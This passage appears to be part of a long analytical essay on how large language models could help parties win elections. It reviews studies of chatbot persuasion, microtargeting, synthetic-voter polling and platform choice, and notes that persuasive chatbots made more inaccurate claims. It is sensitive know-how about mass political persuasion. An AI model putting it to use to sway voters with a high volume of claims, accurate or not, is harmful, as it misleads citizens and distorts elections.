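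LLMs removed one practical obstacle to microtargeting, the need for people to write all the different messages. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) was an early test using GPT-4, which later models have surpassed. GPT-4 wrote 200-word messages on four policy issues for more than 8,000 people. Some participants read a message tailored to facts about themselves, others read one tailored to the wrong facts, and others read one written for a general audience.

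Compared with a control group, the tailored messages moved opinion by 4.8 points and the general ones by 6.2, but the difference between the two could easily be chance. Messages tailored to the wrong facts moved it by 3.1 points. Each additional trait given to GPT-4 added 0.13 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best arguments for a policy may be the ones that appeal to most people. They also suspect that GPT-4 had a crude idea of what particular groups think, so its messages to those groups could come across as stereotyped.

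Other researchers have found more support for tailoring. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports four studies of advertisements matched to a reader's personality, the service that Cambridge Analytica used to sell. Generative AI did the matching. The effects were small but consistent. In a simulation based on them, matching would move an extra 2,490 of every 100,000 people who saw an advertisement past the middle of a five-point scale of how persuasive they found it. These are ratings of the advertisement, so the figure can't be read as 2,490 votes.

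Tailoring can also backfire. LSE Impact Blog's *Nano-targeting or mass appeal* (2025) describes a test of very finely targeted messages about climate policy. Messages that people were predicted to dislike lowered support more than messages they were predicted to like raised it. A party with a mediocre model of its voters might therefore do better with one good message for everyone.

### Conversations with a chatbot

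Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can answer objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this adds. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 LLMs instructed to persuade them of a particular position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and afterwards, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

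In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the average conversation with an AI moved opinion by 9.4 points. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52%. About 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, by contrast, attitudes moved by 2.5 to 4 points, and neither interaction nor microtargeting clearly beat a single generic message. But Hackenburg and colleagues' result should carry more weight because their sample is so large.

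The large number of participants also let the researchers measure the benefit of personalisation precisely. Telling the model about the person, or training it on personal data, added 0.43 points, a real but small benefit that was less than a twentieth of the average effect. Training models to persuade and telling them to concentrate on facts and evidence each helped more. The researchers estimate that an AI with every advantage they tested would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed.

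The persuasive power seems to come from the quantity of information. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Strategies that psychologists and campaigners favour, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

The researchers' automated fact-checker, which they tested against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. Models became less accurate as they became more persuasive, and about 30% of claims were inaccurate under the most persuasive settings. The errors don't appear to be what persuaded people, since one model made more false claims when told to make things up but was no more persuasive. A party would therefore lose little by insisting on accuracy, provided that its chatbot could still produce as many arguments.

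The researchers made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, which may be their most important result for competition between parties. They added a second model that picked the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the small model's effect rose from about 6 to about 9 points. A small party, or one whose views a big AI company would rather not promote, could do the same.

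### Persuading people about candidates

Agreeing with a policy is different from voting for a party. Hause Lin and colleagues tested how chatbots affect candidate choice during real campaigns, and *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) summarises the results.

Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin and colleagues asked 2,306 Americans how likely they were to vote for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Each participant then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for one of the candidates.

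A conversation with a chatbot raised support for the candidate it argued for by about 2 to 3 points on a scale of 0 to 100. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* gives nearly four points for the US trials. Either figure is larger than the usual effect of political advertising and much smaller than the effects on policy opinions. About a third of the effect remained a month later. Similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland also moved voters, while conversations about legalising psychedelic drugs, the subject of a ballot measure in Massachusetts, had double-digit effects. This matches Kalla and Broockman's finding for ordinary campaigning that people are easier to persuade when they have no party label to guide them.

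Chatbots were more persuasive when they discussed a candidate's policies than when they discussed personality, and they moved opponents more than existing supporters. Most of their claims were accurate, but in all three countries chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. This makes the results more impressive in one way, since participants had a chance to resist, but they had also agreed to listen, which most voters have not.

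### AI against professional persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares chatbots with the kind of people a party might otherwise employ to persuade voters. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants discussed one of ten British policy positions by text with either an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

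The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and could win prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Effect on agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
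| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at each point in their old conversations. They then made about 50% more claims, but the improvement in their results was too small to distinguish from chance.

The AI normally answered within a second with nearly 300 words, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers restricted it to roughly the debaters' speed and length, the AI lost its advantage and did exactly as well as the coached debaters. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. So the models' advantage over a champion debater probably comes from how much they can say in the time available, which matters less on a doorstep or over the phone.

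In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. Giving away a small bonus is at least an action, but it is a much smaller decision than changing one's vote.

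The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. Among the 2,782 respondents who had discussed policies 5 to 10 months earlier, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. If a party used chatbots only in spring, very little of the effect would remain by autumn. Continuing the conversations might help, but nobody has yet tested this.

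Some models were accurate more often than the human persuaders, and others much less often. Participants' sense of whether a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false, so voters are unlikely to punish a party for using an inaccurate chatbot unless journalists or opponents expose it.

### From a paid survey to a campaign

Researchers paid people to take part in these experiments, and the typical policy conversation in the 2026 experiments lasted 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that such conditions are hard to reproduce elsewhere. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, in which a voter must first receive a message and then accept it. Survey experiments measure acceptance well, but they almost guarantee that participants receive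 the message.

The comparison with advertising has the same weakness. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven leading models in two survey experiments with 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. But an advertisement takes 30 seconds and reaches people who never asked for it, so it may win more votes even if a conversation is several times as persuasive.

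Voters may also resent targeted or AI-written messages. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) that most research measures how attitudes change when people are made to see a message, and leaves out whether they consider such outreach legitimate. A voter who feels manipulated might hold it against the party, and an experiment that only measures opinions on a policy would miss that.

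Field experiments could settle much of this. Campaigns reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with voters, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite a vendor's case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election. But a month after the US midterms of November 2026, there appears to be no published randomised trial showing how many votes a campaign's chatbot won. Until there is one, any estimate has to be built from assumptions.

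### Converting an experiment into votes

The simplest estimate multiplies the share of voters who finish a conversation by the net share of those voters who switch to the party, and by the share of those switches that last until election day.

Suppose that 2% of voters finish a conversation, 3% of those switch to the party, and half of the effect lasts until election day. In an election with 10 million voters, 200,000 people would finish a conversation, 6,000 would switch, and 3,000 would still vote for the party on election day, raising its vote share by 0.03 percentage points. If those 3,000 all came from its main rival, the margin would move by 6,000 votes, or 0.06 percentage points.

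Lin and colleagues' results imply that roughly three in 100 people would switch their vote, if their stated likelihood of voting for a candidate is literally a probability. If the scale instead measures how warmly they feel about the candidate, fewer might switch, since someone who moves from 20 to 23 out of 100 will still vote for the other side.

Doubling any of the three numbers doubles the result, so how much each one matters depends on how far it could plausibly be from its starting assumption. The table changes one number at a time.

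| Assumption changed | Low value | Gain in vote share, in points | High value | Gain in vote share, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters who finish a conversation (2%) | 0.2% | 0.003 | 20% | 0.3 |
| Net switchers per 100 conversations (3) | 0.13 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Share of the effect that lasts (50%) | 14% | 0.008 | 100% | 0.06 |

The low value for switching is Kalla and Broockman's average for ordinary contact. The high value is close to the effect chatbots have on policy opinions, which is probably more than they could achieve in a general election. The low value for persistence comes from the September 2026 follow-up. The values for reach are guesses, because no experiment has measured it.

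Reach offers the most room for improvement. Persistence can at most double the gain, while getting a fifth of all voters to finish a conversation would multiply it by ten. That would be very hard. Even Obama's volunteers got through to only about one in six of the numbers they tried, and their calls asked much less of people than fifteen minutes of typing.

The main downside risk is that hardly anyone switches their vote. Near a general election, ordinary contact has close to zero effect, and chatbots might face the same resistance. This also makes it hard for an effect to be both large and lasting. A conversation in June may change more minds, but most of that change will have faded by November. A conversation in the last week leaves little time for its effect to fade, but it reaches people who have mostly decided.

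The gain also depends on who agrees to talk. People who open a chat with a party's bot are likely to support that party already, so they cannot switch to it. If three-quarters are already supporters and 3 in 100 of the rest switch, the gain falls from 0.03 points to less than 0.01.

Wide reach can make up for weak persuasion. A mailed letter that reaches half of all voters and wins over one in 800 of those it reaches adds about 0.06 percentage points, twice as much as the chatbot in the original example. The letter's true effect may well be zero, but the campaign could send it without anyone's cooperation.

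Obama won Florida in 2012 by about 0.9 points. To overturn a lead of that size with conversations alone, a campaign would have to get about 29% of all voters to finish one, assuming that 3 in every 100 who do so switch and that half the effect lasts. In a race decided by a few hundred votes, a gain of 0.03 points could be enough. If the rival runs an equally good chatbot, the gains cancel out, but neither side can turn off its chatbot without falling behind.

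## How well models predict what voters want

Campaign messages seldom change many votes in a general election, so a party might gain more by finding out what voters want and offering it to them. A model could help in three ways, each harder than the one before. It could reproduce opinions that polls already measure, such as whether people approve of the president. It could rank messages by how well they persuade. And it could forecast how voters would react to a position that no party has taken, which is what a party most needs to know before it changes its platform.

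Even fairly inaccurate forecasts would be worth having if they were better than the judgment of the people who advise the party now.

### How well professionals judge voters

Political professionals are poor judges of which messages work. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) collected 172 messages that campaigners had used for or against 21 policies, such as legalising marijuana and cancelling student debt. They measured how much each message changed opinions in an experiment with more than 23,000 people. They then asked 1,524 people who work for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy groups, and more than 21,000 members of the public, to predict the effects.

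Political professionals and members of the public both did barely better than chance at predicting which messages persuade. The public expected messages to have larger effects than they do, but after Broockman and colleagues adjusted for that, the professionals were no better at telling a strong message from a weak one. Long experience and expertise in the issue made no real difference. Most of the professionals did relevant work. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) reports that 91% of them were directly involved in developing messages.

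Experts did better in *Politicizing mask-wearing*, where academics and behavioural science practitioners predicted the effects of seven messages about masks more accurately than laypeople did, though all three groups overestimated the effects. But that study tested far fewer messages, all about health behaviour, so it is a weaker guide to political campaigns.

Politicians also misjudge what their voters want. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2018) asked American state politicians how many people in their districts supported particular policies, and compared the answers with survey estimates. Politicians in both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were, Republicans more so than Democrats. A party could correct that mistake with an ordinary poll.

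Many campaigns already test their messages on real people instead of trusting their instincts. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that American campaigns ran on one testing platform in 2018 and 2020, which tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 respondents, or roughly 800 per advertisement. A model should easily predict voters' reactions better than a strategist's instinct, but a party that can afford experiments needs a model that is nearly as accurate as they are, or cheap enough to try out hundreds of ideas that would never get a real test.

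### How a poll of synthetic voters works

Synthetic voters are simulated people, usually LLMs given voter profiles, whom a campaign or researcher polls in place of real ones. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FlockVote*, describe a typical procedure, which they applied to seven swing states in the 2024 presidential election:

1. Population data: they took the make-up of each state from a large US census survey and a separate count of religious membership.
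2. Profiles: they generated 1,000 imaginary voters per state, each with a race, sex, age, occupation, industry, education and religion as well as a home state.
3. Prompts: the model received one profile at a time, a summary of the candidates' positions on the economy, immigration and abortion, and an instruction to answer as that person.
4. Answers: the model returned the probability that the voter would choose Trump, Harris or neither. For one white construction worker aged 45 to 54, it gave Trump 65%.
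5. Weighting: they added up the probabilities for each state.

The last step also requires weighting the answers if the profiles don't match the electorate. Suppose graduates make up 30% of the profiles but 40% of the people who will vote. Each graduate's answer should then count as 1.33 answers, and everyone else's as 0.86. Working out who will vote is as hard for a synthetic poll as for a real one.

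Zhou and colleagues' simulation picked the right winner in six of the seven states and wrongly gave Harris the seventh, Nevada, by 0.17 points. The model they used dates from April 2024, so it could not have memorised the result. But they published after the election, and knowing the result could have influenced their design choices.

Those choices can change the predicted winner. When Zhou and colleagues left out the summaries of the candidates' positions, the model put Harris 8.4 points ahead in Pennsylvania, where polls at the time had Trump ahead by 0.7. With the summaries, the model predicted that Trump would win the state. Much of the accuracy therefore seems to have come from the short summaries, which people wrote, and different ones might have produced a different winner. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that presenting the same facts in a profile in a different order sometimes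 changed the overall result by 10 points or more.

### Predicting votes people have already cast

The method goes back to Argyle and colleagues (2023), who called it silicon sampling. They gave GPT-3, an early LLM, written descriptions of thousands of participants in a long-running academic survey of American voters. GPT-3's predictions matched the participants' actual votes 90% of the time, according to *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* by Verasight, a company that surveys real people. Researchers now use the method both to estimate a group's opinions and to build "digital twins", which are meant to answer as one particular person would (Sleegers, *synthetic respondents*).

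A 90% success rate is less impressive than it sounds, because anyone who knows a voter's ideology can usually guess the vote. Most Americans who call themselves conservative vote Republican, and most who call themselves liberal vote Democratic. The model's training data may also have included information about the election.

A model can also predict most individual votes correctly and still make large errors about groups. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, had two models predict the votes of respondents to the same survey in 2012, 2016 and 2020. For 2020, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got about 780 of 5,141 voters wrong. Many of those mistakes cancelled out, so its estimate of the Democratic share was only 3.1 points off. But it underestimated the Democratic share among men by 10.6 points and overestimated it among women by 3.5. In all three elections, it predicted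 a gap between men's and women's Democratic shares about three times as large as the real one.

The errors came from stereotypes about groups. When Qi and colleagues told Claude only a voter's sex, it gave the same answer all 20 times, so it assigned every member of that sex to one candidate. A full profile weakened this effect but did not remove it. Leaving sex out of the profile reduced the largest error for either sex by 42%, and leaving out education reduced the largest error for any educational group by 64%, without making individual predictions worse. But leaving out race moved Claude's estimate of the Democratic share among Black voters from almost exactly right to 18.5 points too low.

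Two obvious remedies did not work. Asking Claude five times about each voter and taking the majority answer made no difference, because it gave the same answer every time for more than 99% of voters. Telling Claude not to under-represent the preferences of the voter's racial community raised the error for Native Americans in 2020 from 12.4 to 25.8 points. Native Americans were the smallest group, with 89 people, so the exact figures are uncertain.

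Other tests find similar problems on questions of opinion. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, finds that digital twins are a poor guide to public opinion, with particularly large errors for Republicans and Black adults. *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* (Morris and Leff, 2026) summarises earlier tests in which overall results on common political questions were within 4 points of a real survey, but the average error for subgroups was 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest. Kennedy and colleagues found that models were much less accurate for people with unusual combinations of traits, such as Black Republicans. Party strategists are often most interested in voters like these, who don't fit their group's usual pattern and might change sides.

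*Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of two freely available models with real American answers to the World Values Survey. Giving the models a profile with several of a respondent's traits didn't clearly improve the match overall, and in many cases made it worse.

Synthetic voters also disagree with each other too little. Bisbee and colleagues (2024), cited by Verasight, found that synthetic answers vary far less than those of real respondents. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that the models in Pew's tests made some answers look nearly universal. Synthetic voters also rarely give "don't know" as an answer. In an earlier Verasight test quoted by FlowingData, the best model almost never gave that answer about Trump, while about 3% of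 people did. A party that relied on a poll of synthetic voters could mistake a policy that divides its supporters for one that nearly all of them want.

### The midterm elections of 2026

The US midterms in November 2026 allowed a fairer test, because no model could have had access to the results in advance. Democrats gained nine Senate seats and won a 56–44 majority.

Verasight made its forecasts for 14 competitive Senate races five weeks before the vote. For each state, it drew 1,000 profiles and used OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to estimate how each person would vote. The table compares the results with averages of real polls from the same day.

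| | Synthetic voters | Real polls |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin, in points | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Average bias towards Republicans, in points | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Winners called correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The typical error here is a root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it benefits if synthetic ones look bad. The gap is also modest, and the comparison covers only 14 races in one unusual year. But the synthetic voters had help from real surveys, since Verasight had adjusted its profiles to match the 2024 results and Pew's 2026 figures on how many Americans identify with each party.

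Another team, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026), made the opposite error in *Polling Without People*. They gave their synthetic voters life stories, memories of events and, in some cases, recent news, and estimated a Democratic lead of 18.7 points in the national House vote, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. While votes were still being counted, Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, expected the final lead to be about 14 points. By that figure, the synthetic estimate was about 5 points too high, and the polling average was too low by about the same amount.

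Verasight's synthetic voters leaned too Republican and those of Jonaitis and colleagues leaned too Democratic, so a party would have to measure its own system's bias before correcting for it. That bias could change with the next model or the next election.

Real polls also did badly that year. *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that they correctly predicted a Democratic wave but underestimated its size. Morris thinks pollsters mostly reached a representative set of people and then misjudged which of them would vote. Some pollsters did much better than others. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that in six close Senate races, the final polls by The New York Times and Siena were off by an average of 2.1 points, compared with 7.15 for Emerson's. Final polls are easier to get right than forecasts made five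 weeks earlier, so these figures aren't directly comparable with Verasight's. But they suggest that a party that can afford very good polling has little to gain from a synthetic substitute.

Models also draw much of their apparent knowledge from polls. For *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, Wheeler (2026) asked ten chatbots two weeks before the election who would win the Senate. All ten predicted the Democrats when they could read polls and betting markets, but six predicted the Republicans when they couldn't. The test was informal, but it illustrates a problem with replacing polls with models. If parties and newspapers stopped paying for surveys, the models would lose some of their recent evidence.

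### What is known about the commercial tools

Republican campaigns used commercial products of this kind before the midterms. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* describes three of them:

- Aaru creates AI agents that represent the voters of a particular area. A campaign can poll them about a candidate or use them to predict responses to an advertisement.
- MiroFish also simulates people. Campaign staff load in polls and news stories and ask how an event, such as the end of the Iran war, would affect voters.
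- EyesOver scans millions of social media sites a day for changes in public sentiment. It reads what real people write, but people who post about politics may not be typical voters.

Some strategists who used the tools said that Aaru represents local electorates well and is much faster and cheaper than polling, and one called EyesOver "crazy accurate at predicting trends". Axios gives no figures to support these claims, and Aaru does not appear to have published a midterm forecast that anyone could compare with the results. Verasight's test doesn't show how accurate these products are, because it used Verasight's own system, and a commercial product could do better or worse.

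A campaign can have an accurate picture of voters and still lose, particularly if they dislike something it can't change, so the Republican defeat isn't evidence against the tools either. Republican campaigns that also paid for ordinary polls could privately compare them with the tools' predictions. Outsiders would learn much more if vendors published dated forecasts before an election, including those that later proved wrong.

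### Ranking messages

A campaign choosing between two advertisements needs to know which will change more minds. Knowing people's current opinions is not enough, because an advertisement can be popular with people who already agreed with it.

The most encouraging test is in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024), which used GPT-4 to predict the effects in 70 survey experiments on American adults. The predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The correlation was just as high for experiments whose results had not been published when GPT-4 was trained, so memorized results can't explain it.

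GPT-4 might not rank a campaign's leaflets as accurately as it predicted the results of the 70 experiments. Those experiments covered very different subjects, and it is easier to tell a treatment with a large effect from one with hardly any than to choose between ten competent arguments for the same policy. GPT-4's predictions were much less accurate for large studies that compared many treatments aimed at a single outcome. But campaign professionals are barely better than chance at choosing between messages, so a model whose predictions correlate only weakly with the actual effects could still give better advice than they do.

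Predicting individual people's responses is harder still. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared people with their digital twins in 19 studies and found an average correlation of only about 0.20 between their answers, so the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variation between people. A model might therefore be somewhat useful for choosing one message for everybody but of very little use for tailoring messages to individual voters. In experiments with real voters, detailed personal targeting also adds little to a well-tested general message.

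A campaign can combine the two methods by having a model cut 200 draft messages to 20 and then testing those on real people. If the model ranks the drafts poorly, the campaign loses some good ones but still learns which of the remaining 20 work. If it also tests a few drafts chosen at random, it can check whether the drafts the model selected do better, and so whether the ranking is useful.

### Positions that no party has taken

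A party can decide which issues to stress partly by ranking messages, but to choose its positions it must forecast how people would vote if it stood for something else. The evidence that models can predict voters' behavior is weakest for this kind of forecast. A new position has no polling history, and the training data contains no record of how voters responded to it.

The closest available evidence comes from unfamiliar survey questions. Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, tested a system called THESEUS against real surveys. It came within 2.1 points on approval of Trump and 1.8 points on which party people preferred for Congress, but was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Newer models did not solve the problem. Verasight's first report on synthetic samples, as summarised in *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, found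 the same contrast between familiar, highly polarised questions and new ones on which the parties are less divided.

Synthetic voters can show a party which of two platforms would do better, even if the predicted vote shares are wrong, as long as the error is the same for both. Suppose a party would get 40% of the vote with its present, familiar platform and 42% with a new, unfamiliar one. If the model underestimates both by 6 points, it predicts 34% and 36%, and the party still picks the better platform. But if the model underestimates the present platform by 2 points and the new one by 6, it predicts 38% and 36%, and the party keeps the worse platform. THESEUS's results suggest that errors do differ in this way.

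A model may also give too much weight to who a voter is and too little to what the party proposes. Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, tested a similar problem with politicians. They gave models a short profile of each member of the European Parliament and the speeches from a debate, then asked how the member would vote. Their best method scored 0.793, where 1 is perfect and always predicting yes would score 0.666. It was most accurate for centre-left and progressive groups and least accurate for groups at the edges of the political spectrum.

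Kreutner and colleagues then replaced the speeches with invented ones that argued the opposite. With the same model and no step-by-step reasoning, the score fell only from 0.772 to 0.753. So the model could predict most votes from a member's party and country, almost regardless of the arguments. That is reasonable for politicians, who usually follow their party. But if a model treats voters the same way, it will predict that a new platform changes very little, because each voter's profile stays the same.

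Zhou and colleagues' simulation had the opposite problem, since adding a summary of the candidates' positions was enough to change the winner in Pennsylvania. The synthetic voters all received an accurate account of both candidates on three issues, which few real voters get. Real voters tend to hear about a new policy from a headline or a hostile advertisement, if at all, and many don't believe the party will carry it out.

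A party could test its model by recording its forecasts for a few dozen new proposals and then polling voters on them. If the forecasts were accurate, the party would have a reason to use the model on proposals it couldn't afford to poll. But this would only test how well the model predicts poll answers, and people may vote differently once rival parties have attacked a proposal.

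## How many votes a change of platform can win

If a model could predict perfectly how voters would react to any platform, a party using it would gain only the difference between the votes the best platform would win and the votes the party's own choice would have won anyway. That gain is very small if voters barely respond to positions or if the party's strategists already choose well.

### Why two parties might converge

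In a spatial model of elections, voters and parties have positions on a scale, for example from 0 on the far left to 100 on the far right, and each voter prefers the nearest party. The economist Anthony Downs popularized this approach in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957).

Suppose voters are spread evenly along the scale, with the left party at 30 and the right party at 70. Everyone below 50 is closer to the left party, so each party gets half the vote. If the left party moves to 40, the dividing line moves to 55, halfway between 40 and 70, and the party wins 55% of the vote. It keeps everyone to its left because the other party is even further from them. The right party can win back its lost votes by moving towards the centre too. Neither can gain votes by moving once both are at 50, the position of the median voter, who has half the electorate on each side.

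This result, the median voter theorem, depends on several assumptions. There are only two parties, and no third can enter. A single scale covers every issue, and everyone votes for the party nearest to them on that scale. Voters know where the parties stand and believe them. The parties also know where the voters stand, and they care only about winning.

Parties can hold different positions even if every politician wants only to win. *Party Polarization in Legislatures with Office-Motivated Candidates* (Polborn and Snyder, 2017) presents a model in which voters weigh the qualities of their local candidate against the position of the national party, which is that of its median legislator. A candidate in a swing district can't change that position alone. As long as election results are fairly predictable, the parties' positions differ in every stable outcome. A national swing against a party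 also makes it more extreme, since the legislators who keep their seats tend to come from its safest districts.

The assumption that voters sit on a single scale is also doubtful. The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked thousands of Americans to describe their ideal party and had an LLM sort the answers into five groups. Only 8% of people who called themselves moderates described a centrist party (Morris, 2026). Most of the others wanted left-wing or right-wing policies, lower prices, or an overhaul of the political system. A party that moved to the middle of the scale to win these voters might offer most of them nothing they had asked for.

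### Whether moderate candidates do better

In the worked example, moving 10 points along the scale wins 5% of the vote. The number of votes a move wins in practice is hard to measure because parties often run moderates in close districts and more extreme candidates in safe ones, so differences in their results mostly reflect differences between the districts.

In 2015 the political scientist Andrew Hall got around this by studying primaries, the elections in which American parties choose their candidates. He looked at close contests between a relatively moderate candidate and a more extreme one, judging their ideology by who had donated to them. Chance largely decides who wins a near tie, so the districts where the extremist barely won should resemble those where the moderate barely won. In elections to the US House of Representatives from 1980 to 2010, nominating the extremist lowered the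 party's vote share by about 8 to 12 percentage points. In safe districts, nominating the extremist made almost no difference to the party's chance of winning.

Hall has since lowered the estimate. In *Revising 'Who Punishes Extremist Nominees?'*, Hall and Thompson (2025) re-examined their 2018 follow-up study of elections from 2006 to 2014 after the political scientist Adam Bonica pointed out a problem. By chance, extremists had won the close primaries in districts where their party's presidential candidate had previously done 6 to 12 points worse, so the party would probably have struggled there with any nominee. Once Hall and Thompson adjusted for this, most of their estimates were too small to distinguish from zero, and they now advise against relying on the 2018 result. For the longer period from 1980 to 2012, the adjusted penalty is 4 to 5 points. They also warn that recent years have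 had too few close primaries to tell with this method whether the penalty is shrinking.

Good Authority's *Do moderate candidates really do better in elections?* (2025) reviews a study by Handan-Nader, Myers and Hall of state legislative elections from 2000 to 2022. Candidates who were more moderate by one standard deviation, a common measure of how widely candidates differ, won about 1.6 percentage points more of the vote. The advantage in 2020 was half what it had been in 2000. Canes-Wrone and Kistner found a similar decline in House elections up to 2016, but only for challengers. Incumbents gained as much from moderation as before, perhaps because voters know more about them.

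*The Electoral Consequences of Ideological Persuasion* (Bonica, Rhee and Studen, 2025) compared different contests on the same ballot in the same precinct, so the same people were voting in each. A change of one standard deviation in the midpoint between two candidates moved the vote by 0.6 points. The midpoint moves only half as far as a candidate does, so a candidate acting alone would have to move two of those standard deviations to have the same effect. Bailey and Reese also compared contests within districts, for 2020 and 2022. Their abstract, in *Changing Parties* (Lewis, 2025), reports that moderates won higher vote shares, especially in competitive races and elections for governor. The advantage therefore seems to hold where a few votes are most likely to matter.

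All these studies compare candidates, whereas a new platform changes the position of the whole party. Americans increasingly vote for the same party at every level of government, so a candidate who departs from the party line may get little credit from voters. The same change by the national party might win more votes, but studies of close primaries can't measure that effect.

### Whether voters notice

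A new position can't attract voters who never hear about it. *Is Anybody Listening?* (Adams, Ezrow and Somer-Topcu, 2011) found that European voters do not respond to parties' policy statements during elections. *Do Voters Respond to Party Manifestos or to a Wider Information Environment?* (Adams, Ezrow and Somer-Topcu, 2014) looked at positions on European integration and again found that voters did not change their view of a party when its manifesto changed. But voters' views did track those of political experts, who presumably judge a party by its speeches, votes and quarrels as well as its manifesto.

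So voters do seem to learn where parties stand, but not from the manifesto. A party that used an AI model to rewrite a passage deep in its manifesto would probably win no extra votes unless its leaders also talked about the change for months and voted in line with it.

Voters who do learn a candidate's position can react strongly. *Issues, Endorsements, and Vote Choice* followed 31,254 voters in 27 congressional districts through the 2024 elections. Voters were about 14 percentage points more likely to vote for a candidate after learning that they agreed on an issue, and about 14 points less likely after learning that they disagreed. These effects largely cancel out. If 60 of every 100 people who hear about a position like it and 40 dislike it, the candidate gains about 8.4 votes and loses 5.6, for a net gain of 2.8.

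Broockman and Kalla (2026), in *Should Moving to the Middle Win Candidates Votes?*, argue that moderation appears to win few votes because losses on some issues offset gains on others. They showed 6,000 people pairs of imaginary presidential candidates with randomly chosen policy positions. Moving towards the other party won votes on issues where the candidate's own party held an unpopular position, but won nothing or lost votes where a majority already agreed with the party. The average effect across all issues was small even though many people were voting on policy.

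This could make advice on positions more valuable to a party than the studies of moderation imply. Those studies estimate the electoral gain from moving towards the centre in general, while a good adviser would recommend moving only on the issues where it wins votes. Bad advice also becomes more harmful, and models are least reliable on positions that pollsters have never asked about.

### The Democrats' dispute over moderation

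After losing the presidency and Congress in 2024, Democrats argued over how much their positions had hurt them. Bazelon, Pope and Kerr (2025) argue for changing those positions in *Deciding to Win*, written for the centrist political group Welcome. They combine election results and published polls with their own surveys of more than 500,000 voters.

Bazelon and colleagues say that the Democratic Party has moved left on almost every issue since 2012. In a September 2025 poll they cite, 54% of voters called the Democrats too liberal, while 49% called the Republicans too conservative. They also compared the words in the party's 2012 and 2024 platforms and found that the 2024 one had more about climate change, democracy, abortion and identity, and less about the economy and the middle class. They treat the platform as a sign of what the party's elite cares about, though they don't think it decides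 elections. Voters seem to have noticed the change. After the 2024 election, 47% named the economy among their own top three priorities, but only 17% thought it was among the Democrats'.

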